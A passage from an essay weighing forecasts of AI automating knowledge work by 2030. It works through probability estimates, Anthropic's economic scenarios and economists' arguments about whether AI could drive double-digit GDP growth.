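The 35–65% in that row is also not a forecast that Patel will be wrong. Take the middle of the range, 50%. Suppose there is a 70% chance that nobody slows development down, and a 20% chance that firms hand over nearly all knowledge work within three years of such an AI becoming available. The chance of full automation by the end of 2030 through this route is then

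0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 7%

The 70% and 20% are only illustrations. Someone who accepts Patel's argument that a capable AI would be easier to take on than a new employee might use 80% instead of 20%, which would give 28%. People who dismiss slow adoption, as Patel does, therefore have more reason to doubt Patel's forecast.

Anthropic's economic scenarios, published in September 2026, distinguish between what AI can do and what it is used for. They describe the American economy at the end of the decade, and Anthropic doesn't say which is most likely. In the mildest scenario, AI helps workers and has about as much effect as the internet had. In the middle one, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, but firms don't yet use it for all of that work. The economy grows at twice its normal rate, while knowledge workers' wages stall and other people's rise. In the most extreme,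 AI is better than people at nearly every knowledge-work task, does almost all knowledge work on its own, and creates practically no new jobs. GDP grows 15% a year, and unemployment climbs well above the level of a typical recession.

The middle scenario is very close to the world Patel forecast. If American firms used AI for half of what it could do, AI would do a quarter of the country's knowledge work. With a wage bill of around $10 trillion and AI work priced at a tenth of the wage, the labs would earn $250 billion a year from the United States alone, while people would still do the other three quarters of the work.

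Nolan points out that the model behind the scenarios calculates GDP only from what the economy could produce, without accounting for whether anyone could afford to buy it. If millions of office workers lost their income and cut their spending, firms might produce much less than in the extreme scenario. Anthropic acknowledges that the model also leaves out policy responses, financial disruption and possible catastrophes.

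Imas and another economist, Ben Moll, reject predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. They start from a claim that people could be ten times richer in 15 years, which requires growth of 16.6% a year. At that rate, people would be 100 times richer in 30 years. Moll lists five conditions that would all have to be met. Automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has, and AI would have to improve itself through automated research. People would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, and there would have to be enough demand to absorb all the new output. There would also have to be no major cyber incident that destroyed trust and investment.

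If each had an independent 70% chance, all five would happen only about 17% of the time. But an AI that could improve itself would probably also be easier for firms to adopt, so the five aren't independent and their joint chance should be higher.

Moll also suggests that AI insiders expect explosive growth because they see rapid change in their own industry and extend it to the rest of the economy. He compares them to German industry insiders in the 2022 gas crisis, who expected far more damage to the economy than it suffered. The coding boom makes it easy to overgeneralize in this way. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Nolan that apart from coding agents, the labs still haven't built a product that meaningfully raises productivity for most white-collar workers.

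But Moll and Imas are arguing about growth, and knowledge work could be fully automated without 15% growth. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ, automating all cognitive work would raise GDP by a little under a fifth. Spread over ten years, that adds less than two percentage points a year to growth. Erdil and Besiroglu expected nearly the reverse, with AI that could replace remote workers decades away, but the economy doubling every year or two once it arrived.
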